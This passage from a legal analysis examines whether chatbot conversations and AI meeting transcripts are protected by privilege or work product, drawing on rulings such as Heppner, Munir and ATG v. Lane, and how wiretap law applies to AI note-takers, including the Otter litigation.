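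Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats* reports that the hotel may have some of the chats because they could show whether the rabbi meant to harm the company, which bears on punitive damages. This seems sensible, because one account can hold a draft argument for court, a draft insult for social media and a recipe, and only the first is preparation for a case. But users who keep everything in one long conversation will have to show which parts they wrote for the litigation.

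### How far the rulings conflict

The outcomes conflict less than they appear to. Warner had no attorney, so she would have had no attorney-client privilege before Rakoff or any other judge, but she didn't need it. Heppner could not easily have used her argument, because Rule 26 governs civil cases and he was a criminal defendant with his own lawyers. On the podcast *Meet and Confer*, Twigger relayed Judge Rodriguez's view that both decisions were correct under present law but that privilege needs rethinking for the age of AI.

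Judges disagree about whether a represented party's own preparation counts as work product without counsel's direction. Rakoff thinks it doesn't, and the Florida judge thinks it can. The disagreement predates chatbots, as *Shih* shows, and would have arisen even if Heppner had written his reports on paper.

Rakoff and Braswell also disagree about consumer terms. Rakoff found that Anthropic's terms left Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, while Braswell found it "entirely reasonable" to expect some. She didn't need that finding to reach her result, because work-product protection doesn't depend on complete secrecy, but the same disagreement could decide a privilege case. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* treats the choice between "tool" and "third party" as unsettled.

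None of these judges upheld attorney-client privilege for an exchange with a chatbot, and the successful claims were all for work product. All five rulings come from trial-level judges, so none binds courts elsewhere. Crowell's tracker lists no appellate decision, but it is incomplete, since it omits *Tate*.

### Does pasting advice into a chatbot waive privilege?

Suppose a lawyer writes to a client about a contract dispute, and the client pastes the letter into a consumer chatbot and asks what it means. The letter was certainly privileged when it arrived. The argument that the client has now waived the privilege, which is roughly Rakoff's footnote spelled out, goes like this:

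1. By pasting the letter, the client disclosed it to the provider, which is a third party.
2. The provider's terms allow it to train on the text and pass it to others, so the client could not reasonably expect secrecy.
3. No exception for necessary helpers, such as *Kovel*, applies.
4. Voluntary disclosure to a third party without a reasonable expectation of secrecy waives privilege.

The fourth premise is ordinary law. Patti gives the most direct reply to the first premise, which is that an AI program is a tool and one cannot disclose a secret to a tool. But the provider usually stores the text, whatever one calls the program. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, published by Lawfare, give a better version of this reply. They think Heppner rightly lost, but they criticise Rakoff for treating Claude as software when he asked whether it could be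 a lawyer, and almost as a person when he asked whether Heppner had shared secrets with it. Uploading a file to a cloud service and discussing the same file with a chatbot may send it to the same computers. If the file stays confidential when it is uploaded, discussing it in a conversation shouldn't change that.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Curl and Kshirsagar note that Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal technology services have terms similar to Anthropic's. On Rakoff's reasoning, a client could lose privilege by drafting a letter to her lawyer in an online word processor. They cite a New Jersey Supreme Court ruling that an employee kept privilege in personal email she opened on a work computer, despite her employer's monitoring policy. They also cite a 2024 decision by the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Rakoff's, that Google's terms did not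 eliminate a user's expectation of privacy from the government in his email.

The history of email and cloud storage supports them. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) notes that some ethics opinions once warned lawyers against ordinary email, and that cloud storage caused similar alarm. In both cases the profession came to ask whether the lawyer had taken reasonable precautions. Magistrate Judge Peterson made much the same comparison on a panel described in HaystackID's *The Prompt Is Now Evidence*. Lawyers already send privileged messages through Gmail, and if storing them with an outside company ended confidentiality, little in modern practice would stay privileged.

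The comparison with email is good but imperfect. An email provider carries a message to the lawyer, whereas a chatbot exchange may not involve a lawyer. The comparison can therefore help show that a client kept a secret, but it cannot make a private query a legal consultation. The American Bar Association's opinions on email and generative AI, which Curl and Kshirsagar cite, also tell lawyers to vet their vendors, but a client with a free account has probably not vetted any. Finally, as Braswell acknowledged, the decisions about email and government searches concern a different right.

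Another difference is that a provider may train a model on a privileged letter, and the model might in principle reproduce parts of it for a stranger. Curl and Kshirsagar regard it as an open question whether memorisation counts as disclosure. Opting out of training removes this problem, but usually not the provider's right to give data to the authorities.

The third premise depends on what the client wanted. Someone who cannot understand the letter without help has a better *Kovel* argument than someone who wants a second opinion, and Rakoff left open the possibility of protecting work that counsel directs. Debevoise's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026) advises clients who use AI at a lawyer's direction to say so in their prompts. That would help prove who asked for the work, but it would not change the provider's terms, so it answers only part of Rakoff's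 objection.

Curl and Kshirsagar propose that courts ask whether the client prepared the material for counsel, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it secret. This is a better test than relying on the privacy policy alone, since few users read such policies and none negotiate them. But the policy is still relevant, because choosing a service that openly reserves the right to train on what users submit is some evidence of how carefully the client protected the material. A court that weighed the policy along with these other factors would probably excuse many clients who pasted in a letter just to understand it, but fewer who pasted in a whole case file.

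### The English view of public chatbots

English judges have taken a harder line, although so far only in a misconduct case. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), usually called *Munir*, a solicitor in immigration proceedings had admitted putting client documents into ChatGPT. Judge Fiona Lindsley wrote that doing so is "to place this information on the internet in the public domain", and therefore breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that she required any lawyer who does this to self-report to the regulator. However, she considered "closed source" tools, naming Microsoft Copilot, suitable for tasks such as summarising.

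The tribunal's practical warning is sound, but its description of the technology is not. Pasting a letter into ChatGPT doesn't publish it on the internet, and an opponent cannot look it up there. The tribunal also called ChatGPT "open-source", a term that normally describes software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. An open-source model running on a law firm's own computer may be the safest option. The risk depends on who receives the text and what they may do with it. The barrister Peter Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that understanding what happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read *Munir*.

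English courts have long allowed a client to show privileged advice to an outsider in confidence without losing privilege against everyone else. The *Munir* tribunal's claim of automatic waiver therefore depends heavily on the text having become public. The tribunal may have drawn on the October 2025 official guidance for judges, quoted in Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away*, which says that judges should treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". That is prudent advice for a judge with a confidential file, but it doesn't establish who has seen a given prompt. Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution* describes *Munir* as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on privilege and AI tools. A court hearing a real dispute over privilege may take a different view.

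### Should there be an AI privilege?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants lawmakers to protect conversations with AI much as they protect conversations with a lawyer or doctor. The best argument for this is that people already confide in chatbots, often because they can't afford a professional. Braswell's observation in her *Morgan* order that AI might for the first time make it manageable for people to represent themselves supports part of this argument. It would discourage them from using AI if an opponent had the right to read every question they asked.

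The law professor Ira Robbins argued the opposite in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), which Rakoff quoted in *Heppner*. Robbins says recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship". A client's relationship is with a licensed professional who has a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first and faces discipline for breaching it. Claude has no licence, so it can't be disciplined by losing one. This is a good reason for a judge not to extend the existing privilege to chatbots, but it doesn't show that a legislature would be wrong to create a new one. A statute could impose duties on providers, for example by forbidding them to train on protected conversations or disclose them voluntarily.

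Deciding what the privilege would cover is harder. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, a diary and a search engine. If every exchange were privileged, Boteach could have withheld from the hotel whatever he told an AI about his intentions, even though the hotel could obtain the same words from an email to a friend. A privilege limited to requests for legal or medical advice would be easier to defend, but judges would still have to decide which chats qualified.

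Altman's company also has a stake in the answer, because lawyers suing OpenAI want its users' chat logs as evidence and a broad privilege could help the company withhold them. He may still be right about users, but their interests should be considered separately from the provider's. Curl and Kshirsagar prefer to use consumer protection law and other regulation to limit what AI companies may keep and use. This would reduce the risk that a provider misuses a conversation, while still allowing courts to order its disclosure. It would not help a litigant whose opponent demands the chats directly, and the work-product rules would still matter most to that litigant.

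### A client who needs an AI translator

Curl and Kshirsagar overstate *Heppner* when they begin their article by saying that, after the ruling, a defendant who uses an AI translator does not keep attorney-client privilege. Heppner asked Claude questions with no lawyer taking part. A client who speaks to her lawyer through a translation app is communicating with a lawyer to get legal advice, so only confidentiality is in doubt.

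*Kovel* helps her considerably, because Judge Friendly's examples included a client who brings her own interpreter. She may not even need her lawyer's direction, which Heppner lacked. But *Kovel* also requires the client to speak in confidence, and the provider's terms could cause trouble on that point. If a human interpreter announced before the meeting that she would use what she heard as material for her training courses and might pass it to regulators, a judge could reasonably ask why the client went ahead. The consumer terms in *Heppner* came close to such an announcement.

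However, the client may have had no alternative to the app. Human interpreters in legal settings charge $50 to $150 an hour, according to Curl and Kshirsagar. If using the app ends the privilege and using an interpreter doesn't, a client who can't afford an interpreter can't speak to her lawyer in confidence. Courts extended the privilege to conversations through interpreters so that clients could get legal advice at all, and a client who can't afford one needs that protection more than most. A judge should therefore uphold the privilege where the app was reasonably necessary, and probably would. Her lawyer can remove most of the doubt by supplying a translation app whose provider has agreed not to train on the conversation or disclose it.

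Her privilege claim weakens as she moves away from translation. That evening she pastes the lawyer's follow-up letter into the same app, which is still translation but without the lawyer present. Then she asks whether she should accept the prosecutor's offer. That question seeks the chatbot's own advice and looks much like what Heppner did. Work product might protect it in a court that doesn't require counsel's direction. If her problem were a lease or a tax return, with no litigation expected, she couldn't fall back on work product.

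### An employee using a company-licensed tool

Courts have yet to issue a ruling of this kind in the harder commercial case, where a party represented by a lawyer uses an enterprise AI tool, one licensed to an organisation on business terms. National Law Review regards this case as the one that matters most. Suppose the company in the gas talks has such a tool, under a contract that forbids the vendor to train on the company's data or disclose it, and lets the company delete it.

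Outside counsel writes to the company's contracts manager about whether the company can terminate its agreement with the ministry, and the manager asks the tool to shorten the letter for the chief executive. The letter was already privileged, and the provider is doing roughly what a cloud storage company does. Rakoff's objections to Anthropic's consumer terms mostly don't apply here. Goodwin's *Proceed with Caution* (2026) reads *Munir* as distinguishing tools that retain and use what people upload from those that do not, and the company could rely on that distinction in England. Debevoise says that an enterprise version should strengthen a claim of privilege but doesn't guarantee it, which seems about right until a court decides the point.

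The claim is much weaker if the manager asks the tool on his own initiative whether the company can terminate. He may have kept the exchange secret, but he has not consulted a lawyer, and under *Heppner* forwarding the answer to one does not make the exchange privileged. If counsel asked him to run the query and report back, he could argue that the tool acted as the lawyer's agent, a possibility Rakoff left open. If litigation with the ministry was likely, he could also claim work product, and would have a better chance in a court that follows the Florida ruling than in Rakoff's court.

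A different employee, who thinks the company has underpaid her, might use the same tool to prepare a claim against it. The contract protects the company's data, and the company's administrators may be able to read what she types. She would be storing her preparation with her opponent, and that sort of disclosure does waive work product. The New Jersey email ruling might help her a little, but the employee in that case used a personal account. She would be safer preparing her claim in a personal chatbot account, even on consumer terms, because its provider is not her opponent.

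## AI transcripts of legal and board meetings

A client who consults a lawyer while an AI note-taker records has a stronger claim to privilege than Heppner had for his exchanges with Claude, because the client is seeking advice from a lawyer who is in the conversation. The conversation starts out privileged, and the dispute is over how the recording affects that privilege. A court might hold that the provider's access waived it. Even if the court finds no waiver, the transcript may contain a lot that was never privileged, and the software may send it to people who shouldn't have it. Lawyers often warn about these risks as if they were one, but a better contract with the provider mainly reduces the risk of waiver.

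### Does the provider's access waive privilege?

Courts had not squarely addressed how privilege applies to AI meeting transcripts by June 2026, according to a memorandum by the law firm Cahill, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings*. In August, columnists for the New York State Bar Association still relied on *Heppner*, which they read as holding that privilege ends once the user lets an AI company listen in. Their reading is too broad, because the ruling also rested on other grounds and concerned a consumer product.

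The arguments about whether using an AI note-taker waives privilege are much the same as for pasting a privileged letter into a chatbot, except that a note-taker's job is closer to a typist's, which helps the client under *Kovel*. The client's case is good where the contract bars the provider from training on the transcript or disclosing it, and weaker under consumer terms.

Who turned on the tool also matters, because normally only management can give up a company's privilege. If the company's aide in the gas talks carries her transcribing laptop into the private room, the ministry can't just argue that the company chose to disclose its lawyers' advice. It would have to argue that the company was careless enough to lose the privilege. A general counsel who records every legal meeting on a free account comes much closer to choosing disclosure.

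If a court finds that privilege was waived, the waiver could extend beyond the recorded meeting. Cahill cites a 1981 appeals court decision, *Weil*, for the traditional rule that voluntarily disclosing one privileged communication waives privilege for others on the same subject. Rule 502(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has since narrowed this rule for disclosures in federal proceedings. The waiver now extends to other communications only if it was intentional and fairness requires the court to consider them too.

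### Which parts of a transcript are privileged?

A transcript of a privileged conversation is generally as privileged as the conversation, and recording a business discussion doesn't make it privileged. If a board spends twenty minutes of a two-hour meeting on legal advice, an opponent can usually demand the record of the rest. The company's lawyers can black out a paragraph or two of ordinary minutes, but they have to go through a transcript line by line, and directors often mix legal and commercial points in one sentence.

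An AI summary can make it harder to establish privilege, which depends on who said what to whom, and why. If the software records the finance director as the speaker of a lawyer's warning, or merges the two people's remarks into one bullet point, the company may struggle to prove that the passage records legal advice.

Work-product protection is a possible fallback, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) calls it limited and dependent on the facts. Transcripts that software makes of every meeting by default aren't prepared for litigation. Courts also give their strongest protection to a lawyer's own thinking, which shows in what the lawyer chose to write down, and a verbatim transcript involves no such choice.

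### ATG v. Lane: the minutes and the transcripts

Empery Digital, a listed company, held Bitcoin as its main asset. By January 2026 its market value was only 73% of the value of its Bitcoin, so an investor who took control and sold the coins could profit from the gap. An activist fund, ATG, had bought 10.4% of the shares by the end of the month. On 2 February the board adopted a rights plan, a defence meant to deter any stockholder from reaching a 12.5% stake.

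The official minutes record that the plan would protect stockholders while the company worked to close the gap. AI-generated transcripts of the same meeting, which became exhibits in *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Ryan Lane* (2026), also record the chairman, Ryan Lane, telling the directors that capping ATG's stake would limit its profit and make it "not worth it" to run rival candidates for the board. He called the plan "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position."

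ATG nominated nine candidates anyway, and the board met on 26 March to consider them. The directors suspected that ATG's founder, Gabi Gliksberg, was secretly working with another investor, Tice Brown, who wanted the Bitcoin sold. According to the AI transcript, Lane said he did not know this to be true but called the "narrative" a "powerful part" of the rejection. In the same transcript, someone says that the rejection letter "threw [in] the kitchen sink", and Lane acknowledges that the objective was to reject the nomination and see what the two investors did. The board unanimously rejected the nomination.

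On 28 August, Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for ATG. Empery's bylaws did not require ATG to disclose any coordination with Brown, or its bet against Bitcoin, so the board had no contractual ground for the rejection. The directors also breached their fiduciary duties by keeping ATG's candidates off the ballot when they could have put their objections to the stockholders.

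The transcripts make the story more vivid, but ATG would probably have won without them. The bylaws would have read the same if nobody had recorded anything. On fiduciary duty, Will assumed, without deciding, that the board had reasonably perceived a legitimate threat, and still found the rejection disproportionate. The AI records even gave the directors some help. Notes of a meeting on 16 March recorded Lane's belief that Brown and ATG were acting together, which fits the directors' claim that their suspicion was real. (Will quotes Brown's first name from those notes as "T[i]ce", so the software had apparently misspelled it.)

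The judge did not have to choose between the two records, because a rights plan can protect stockholders and also keep directors in office. The minutes gave only the more respectable reason. Sidley's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don't Match* (2026) notes that both sides submitted the transcripts as joint exhibits and that there is no sign of a dispute over their reliability. Will therefore did not rule on whether an AI transcript should prevail over approved minutes. She also did not discuss whether any of the recorded discussion was privileged, although the directors had received counsel's draft rejection letters the day before the March meeting.

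She left several claims for a later decision, including challenges to other defensive measures and ATG's request for a fee based on the board's dropping the rights plan in July. Lane's remark about staying in position concerned that plan, so it may matter more in that decision than it did in August.

By contrast, a federal court in South Carolina declined to consider auto-generated transcripts in *Dixon v. Royal Live Oaks Academy of the Arts* (2024) because they contained errors, according to Bloomberg Government. A party that thinks a transcript is wrong should therefore object, probably before agreeing to a joint exhibit list.

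### What lawyers owe their clients

The rules for lawyers have become stricter as recording has become easier. The American Bar Association (ABA) held in *Electronic Recordings by Lawyers Without the Knowledge of All Participants* (2001) that a lawyer who secretly records someone does not necessarily breach its model rules. Its committee disagreed on whether this applied to recording clients, but all its members thought secretly recording them was inadvisable. The ABA's first general opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, set baseline requirements for using newer tools. According to Litigator Tracker's *AI Professional Ethics*, the main ones include protecting client confidences, understanding the technology, checking its output and obtaining informed consent.

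The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued in December 2025, gives the most detailed guidance on note-takers. It is advisory, and its central rule is that a lawyer must tell the client and get consent before any AI tool records a call. According to Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*, the committee rejected the argument that an AI summary is just a better version of a lawyer's notes, even for tools that delete the audio, because people speak differently when they know that someone is making a verbatim record. British Columbia's rule, quoted in the Law Society of British Columbia's *Ethics Advisory Use of recording devices*, is more lenient. A lawyer must inform the client but does not need consent, and a client who objects can end the conversation.

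Under the New York opinion, lawyers should also know a tool's default settings, consider whether a recording serves the client, and check each transcript or summary before relying on it. MyShingle's *NYSBA Weighs In on AI Call Recording* (2025), a post on a blog for lawyers, calls the opinion's caveats "rather obvious". They are, but following them takes time, and a lawyer who has to check an hour's transcript while the details are fresh loses much of the time the software saved.

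Clients may record their lawyers without following these rules, and then the lawyer can't control where the recording goes or correct its mistakes. The opinion suggests that the lawyer ask the client not to record, warn of the risks, or add a term to the engagement letter saying that an AI record does not count against the lawyer unless the client promptly shares it for review. The New York State Bar Association columnists think the letter may ban client recording, if it doesn't mislead the client about when the lawyer could withdraw or treat the client as having agreed to the withdrawal in advance.

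They also argue that lawyers have a duty to take reasonable steps to stop clients from losing privilege by accident. They base this on a comment to New York's confidentiality rule that mentions people "participating in the representation", but that phrase more naturally refers to the lawyer's helpers than to the client. The duty to explain matters to the client, which they also cite, is a better basis for the same advice. 2Civility's *When AI Notetakers Enter Your Client Meetings*, from Illinois' commission on lawyers' professionalism, goes further and suggests that lawyers consider whether to continue if a client insists on an unvetted tool. That seems excessive for most matters, especially if the client has no other way to follow the advice.

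The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers not to rely on a vendor's general marketing assurances, and to get the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that presents material risks. The California Legislature's *SB 574* (2026), which the governor approved on 30 September, restricts what lawyers may enter into generative AI. California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) describes it as barring private client information from nonconfidential tools. Neither the guidance nor the statute was written mainly for note-takers, but a lawyer who lets one listen to a client is arguably entering the client's words into it, though not if the client brought the tool.

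A new Oregon State Bar opinion covers a related case, AI agents that question prospective clients before any lawyer speaks to them. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that the opinion allows this, with qualifications.

### Keeping, deleting and sharing transcripts

A company can share a transcript of legal advice with employees who need it for their work without ending privilege. But a transcript sent to everyone on the invitation list may reach an outside consultant, a banker or an employee who left the project months ago, and one saved in a shared folder may be open to a whole department. An opponent can then argue that the company didn't treat the advice as confidential. Sending notes only to the organiser, who forwards them by hand, removes most of this risk and takes little effort.

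Deletion is harder because the law sometimes forbids it. The New York City opinion tells firms to set a retention policy, disclose it to clients and follow it. A board could, for instance, delete the AI transcript once the directors have approved the minutes. This is legitimate until the company should expect litigation, at which point it must preserve relevant records. That duty may also cover transcripts on a vendor's servers, depending on whether courts decide that the customer controls them.

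A second ruling in the Empery dispute shows how early that duty can begin. In a letter opinion of 2 September, *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Ryan Lane, et al* (2026), Will found that ATG should have expected litigation by 12 February, when Empery's lawyers rejected its demand for changes to the board. That was almost two months before ATG sued. Gliksberg did not turn off auto-delete in Signal and WhatsApp until 14 April, more than two weeks after his lawyers formally told him to preserve evidence. Will ordered ATG to pay the other side's reasonable costs of pursuing the lost messages.

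The ruling concerned chat messages, but the same duty to preserve records would cover AI transcripts. The meeting about the rights plan took place ten days before the date Will chose as the start of ATG's duty. She made no finding on when Empery's duty began, but under a policy of deleting transcripts after the next board meeting, the deletion could easily have come after that duty began. Companies often have to keep the transcripts of contested meetings, which are the ones they most want to delete.

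### A bot left running

In this variant of the gas talks, the two sides are litigating in a US federal court, and their lawyers are discussing evidence on a video call that the company hosts. The ministry's team hangs up at noon. The company's team stays on to ask counsel whether it could accept 35 per cent. The company's AI note-taker is still running, and at 12.20 it emails a summary to everyone on the invitation, including the ministry's lawyers.

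Under Rule 502(b), an inadvertent disclosure in a federal proceeding, or to a federal office or agency, does not waive privilege or work-product protection if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. The ministry might argue that a call between lawyers isn't part of the proceeding, since the rule most clearly covers documents produced in discovery. If the rule applies, the company can easily show that the disclosure was inadvertent.

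Showing reasonable precautions is harder. A judge would want to know whether anyone had checked the sharing settings, and whether the team had a habit of starting a new call for private discussions. Ignorance of the settings is a poor excuse, because professional guidance tells lawyers to learn their tools' defaults. The email both helps and hurts the company on prompt correction, because it reaches the company's staff at the same moment as the ministry's. The company has a good case if its staff write to the ministry's lawyers within the hour and revoke any link to the transcript, but probably not if they leave the email unread for three weeks.

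Under the ABA's model rules, a lawyer who receives a document that was obviously sent by mistake must promptly tell the sender. If the material was produced in discovery, the federal civil rules also require the recipient, once notified, to return, set aside or destroy it, and not to use it until the court decides any dispute. But the ministry's negotiator may already have read "35 per cent", and even if the rule keeps the summary out of evidence, it won't restore the company's bargaining position.

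The bot could instead belong to the ministry and stay in the call after the ministry's team leaves. The company would then have discussed its strategy in front of an opponent's recorder, even though it sent nothing. If the bot was visible in the participant list, a court might well find that the company took too little care. The company's position is much better if the ministry left the bot there on purpose, because courts today generally don't let an eavesdropper defeat the privilege of people who took reasonable precautions. The recording may also be illegal.

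The original gas talks involve no federal case, so Rule 502(b) wouldn't apply directly. Before Congress enacted it in 2008, a few US courts treated any accidental disclosure as a waiver and a few found a waiver only if the holder intended one, while most weighed how careful the holder had been. Whether privilege survives an accidental disclosure in a private negotiation may still depend on which approach the local court follows. The delegations can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance to return accidental recordings unread and not to treat them as a waiver. Such an agreement binds only its parties, but in federal litigation a judge can issue an order under Rule 502(d) that protects the privilege against outsiders too.

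### Is it worth recording at all?

Recording is most justified when a client would otherwise miss part of the advice. 2Civility points out that a transcript can help people who are deaf or hard of hearing, or who have trouble with the language, and that any client can reread it later. A recording may also settle a dispute over what the lawyer advised. The New York City opinion notes that it could support an advice-of-counsel defence, in which an accused person claims to have relied on a lawyer. But that defence normally means giving up privilege on the subject, so the recording is useful only to a client willing to disclose the advice.

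The usual objection to AI transcription is that people hold back when software records every word. Lawyers may stop thinking aloud about a case's weaknesses, and clients may leave out embarrassing facts. This is plausible, but its proponents cite professional experience rather than measurements. The Empery transcripts are weak evidence against it, since Lane spoke freely at meetings that software was transcribing, though Will made no finding on whether he knew about the transcription.

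Candour also matters more in some meetings than in others. Privilege exists so that clients will tell lawyers the truth, and a client who holds back gets worse advice. Sidley raises a related and fair concern about boards, that a director may play devil's advocate and a transcript would preserve the remark as though it were a settled view. It adds that boards act by majority, so one member's comment may have had little influence. However, stockholders have a legitimate interest in knowing why directors adopted a measure that protects their own jobs. Stockholders learned less about those reasons from Empery's minutes than from the transcript.

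Accuracy is usually an argument for recording, but it depends on someone checking the transcript. Human notes contain mistakes too, but a reader can see that they are one person's account. A transcript with names and timestamps looks authoritative even where the software has confused two speakers or missed sarcasm. Years later, the participants may not remember enough to correct it. A lawyer who corrects a transcript when litigation is likely should also keep the original, or the correction may look like tampering.

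For most privileged conversations, a lawyer's own notes are enough and carry less risk than an AI transcript. If the client needs a full record, the lawyer can supply a tool on negotiated terms, check the transcript and agree with the client when to delete it. A board has more reason to use AI for routine business, especially drafting minutes, and can turn it off when counsel speaks. The board also has to check that nothing else is making a record, such as a live interpreting tool that saves the text it translates.

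## Recording without notice: consent and wiretap law

Wiretap laws limit who may listen to or record a conversation, so an aide who secretly uses AI to transcribe a negotiation may break the law even if no privilege is at stake. Most wiretap litigation over AI tools concerns whether the other participants consented and whether the software company counts as a separate listener.

### One party's consent or everyone's

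Intercepting a conversation roughly means acquiring its contents while they are passing between people. Software that transcribes a video call live does this, but a person who forwards the finished transcript doesn't. Eavesdropping means secretly listening to other people's conversations. Consent can be express, or a court can infer it from circumstances showing that someone knowingly agreed, typically by continuing to talk after a warning.

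Under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant's consent is generally enough to record a conversation. The company's aide in the gas talks takes part in the joint session, so federal law lets her transcribe it without telling the ministry. Her consent doesn't cover conversations she isn't part of, so if her laptop keeps transcribing while the ministry's team confers alone in the meeting room, nobody in that conversation has consented. The act covers only intentional interception, so she commits an offence if she left the laptop there to record them, but probably not if she forgot it.

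One participant's consent is also not enough if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy). *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) states that the wrongful act must be independent of the interception. An aide who records the minister to blackmail him falls within this exception, while one who only wants accurate minutes doesn't.

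Section 631 of California's Penal Code forbids tapping a telephone line, and forbids reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. It also forbids using information obtained in these ways, or helping someone else do any of this. Section 632 forbids using a device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential communication, whether in person or on a call, without everyone's consent. A communication is confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Violating either section is a crime, and a victim can also sue for $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss.

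A participant can't eavesdrop on her own conversation, so section 631 doesn't prohibit the aide from recording it herself, but section 632 prohibits it if the talks are confidential. Section 631 matters more for the provider, and for the aide if the provider is an eavesdropper and she gave it access to the conversation.

### Extension or separate listener

California judges begin with two telephone cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own call and later played the tape to other people. A state appeals court found no eavesdropping, because the other speaker knew the man was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked a friend to listen on an extension while she talked to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that this was illegal, distinguishing between repeating a conversation afterwards and sending it live to an "unannounced second auditor". An online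 note-taker resembles the tape recorder because a participant switches it on, but it also resembles the friend because an outside company receives the words immediately.

Noom, a weight-loss company, used FullStory's software to record what visitors typed and clicked on its website. FullStory kept the data on its own servers, but the plaintiffs didn't allege that it used the data for itself. In *Graham v. Noom, Inc.* (2021), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that FullStory was an "extension" of Noom, like a tape recorder, and therefore not an eavesdropper.

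Judge Charles Breyer of the same court disagreed in *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (2023), which concerned similar software on an insurance website. He pointed out that section 631 already has a separate clause about using intercepted information, which would be largely redundant if a vendor counted as a listener only when it used the data. He added that the court in *Ribas* had not asked what the friend meant to do with what she heard. Breyer therefore asked whether the vendor was able to use the recording for its own purposes, a question lawyers now call the capability test. Javier lost because he had sued too late.

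*Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025) extended the test to AI that handles telephone calls. Google's customer-service product can talk to callers itself, or transcribe the call and suggest replies to a human agent. Google argued that it had only supplied a tool, and that it could train its models on the calls only if its business customer agreed. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the court rejected both arguments because alleging that Google had the capability was enough. The court relied on Google's terms, which disclosed that it might use the data with the customer's permission, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). The court also rejected Google's argument that its software was not a "person" who could break the law, because Google is a legal person and had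 acted through the software. So even if an AI program is only a tool, as Judge Patti wrote in *Warner*, the company running it can still be an eavesdropper.

Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (August 2025). Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in California to order a pizza and gave her name, address and card details to ConverseNow's AI voice assistant, which had answered in the restaurant's name. ConverseNow argued that it was a party to the call, but Illston noted that Taylor thought she was talking to Domino's. The company also argued that customers have no privacy or confidentiality interest in their choice of pizza toppings. Illston replied that the card details and address could make the call confidential, and let the case proceed.

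More courts are applying the capability test, but not all do. *Another California Court Rejects Privacy Claims Targeting Online Chat Feature* (Inside Class Actions, 2025) reports that a federal judge in San Diego dismissed claims in 2024 against the gym company Tonal over an outside firm's chat software. The plaintiff sued only Tonal, so businesses that use these tools can be targets as well as the companies that make them. In November 2025 another judge in the same court let a California claim against Invoca go forward. The law firm Holland & Knight finds no bright-line rule.

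The choice of test also affects fewer cases than one might expect from the debate over it. Taylor quoted ConverseNow's claims that its system learned from millions of conversations a month, so she could probably have met Beeler's standard too. The choice is decisive in a case like *Ambriz*, where the provider could use the conversations but nobody alleges that it has.

Breyer's reading fits the statute better, but "capability" is ambiguous. Almost any company that processes readable text on its own servers is technically able to use it. If that were enough, an ordinary video platform could be an eavesdropper on the calls it carries. Under a narrower reading, capability would depend on what the provider is allowed to do, so a contract that bars the provider from any use of its own would make it more like a tape recorder. This reading seems preferable because it penalises providers that keep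 a right to exploit what they hear, without reaching every cloud service. But a judge could answer that a provider that promises not to use a recording is still able to use it.

Contracts therefore need careful wording. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* advises businesses to prohibit vendors from training on their data "without explicit consent". If that means the customer's consent, the arrangement is similar to the one that failed to protect Google. A flat ban on training would be safer, and software that runs entirely on the user's device avoids the problem.

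### The Otter case

The best-known case about a meeting note-taker is *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. It began with *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc.* (2025), filed by Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account but had joined a Zoom meeting in February 2025 in which another participant used Otter. A judge combined his suit with several others that October.

Brewer's complaint alleges that Otter's bot asks only the host for permission to join, and that if the host has linked a meeting account to Otter, the bot might not ask anyone. Otter can email participants before a meeting, but a screenshot in the complaint shows that this setting is off by default. According to the privacy policy quoted in the complaint, Otter trains its AI on "de-identified" audio and on transcripts that may contain personal information. In the policy, Otter tells account holders to make sure they have permission from co-workers,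 friends and others.

In their combined complaint, the plaintiffs also allege that Otter takes screenshots and creates voiceprints that identify speakers across meetings, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). Besides wiretapping, they allege unauthorised access to their computers, breaches of Illinois' biometric privacy law and several other privacy and unfair-competition violations.

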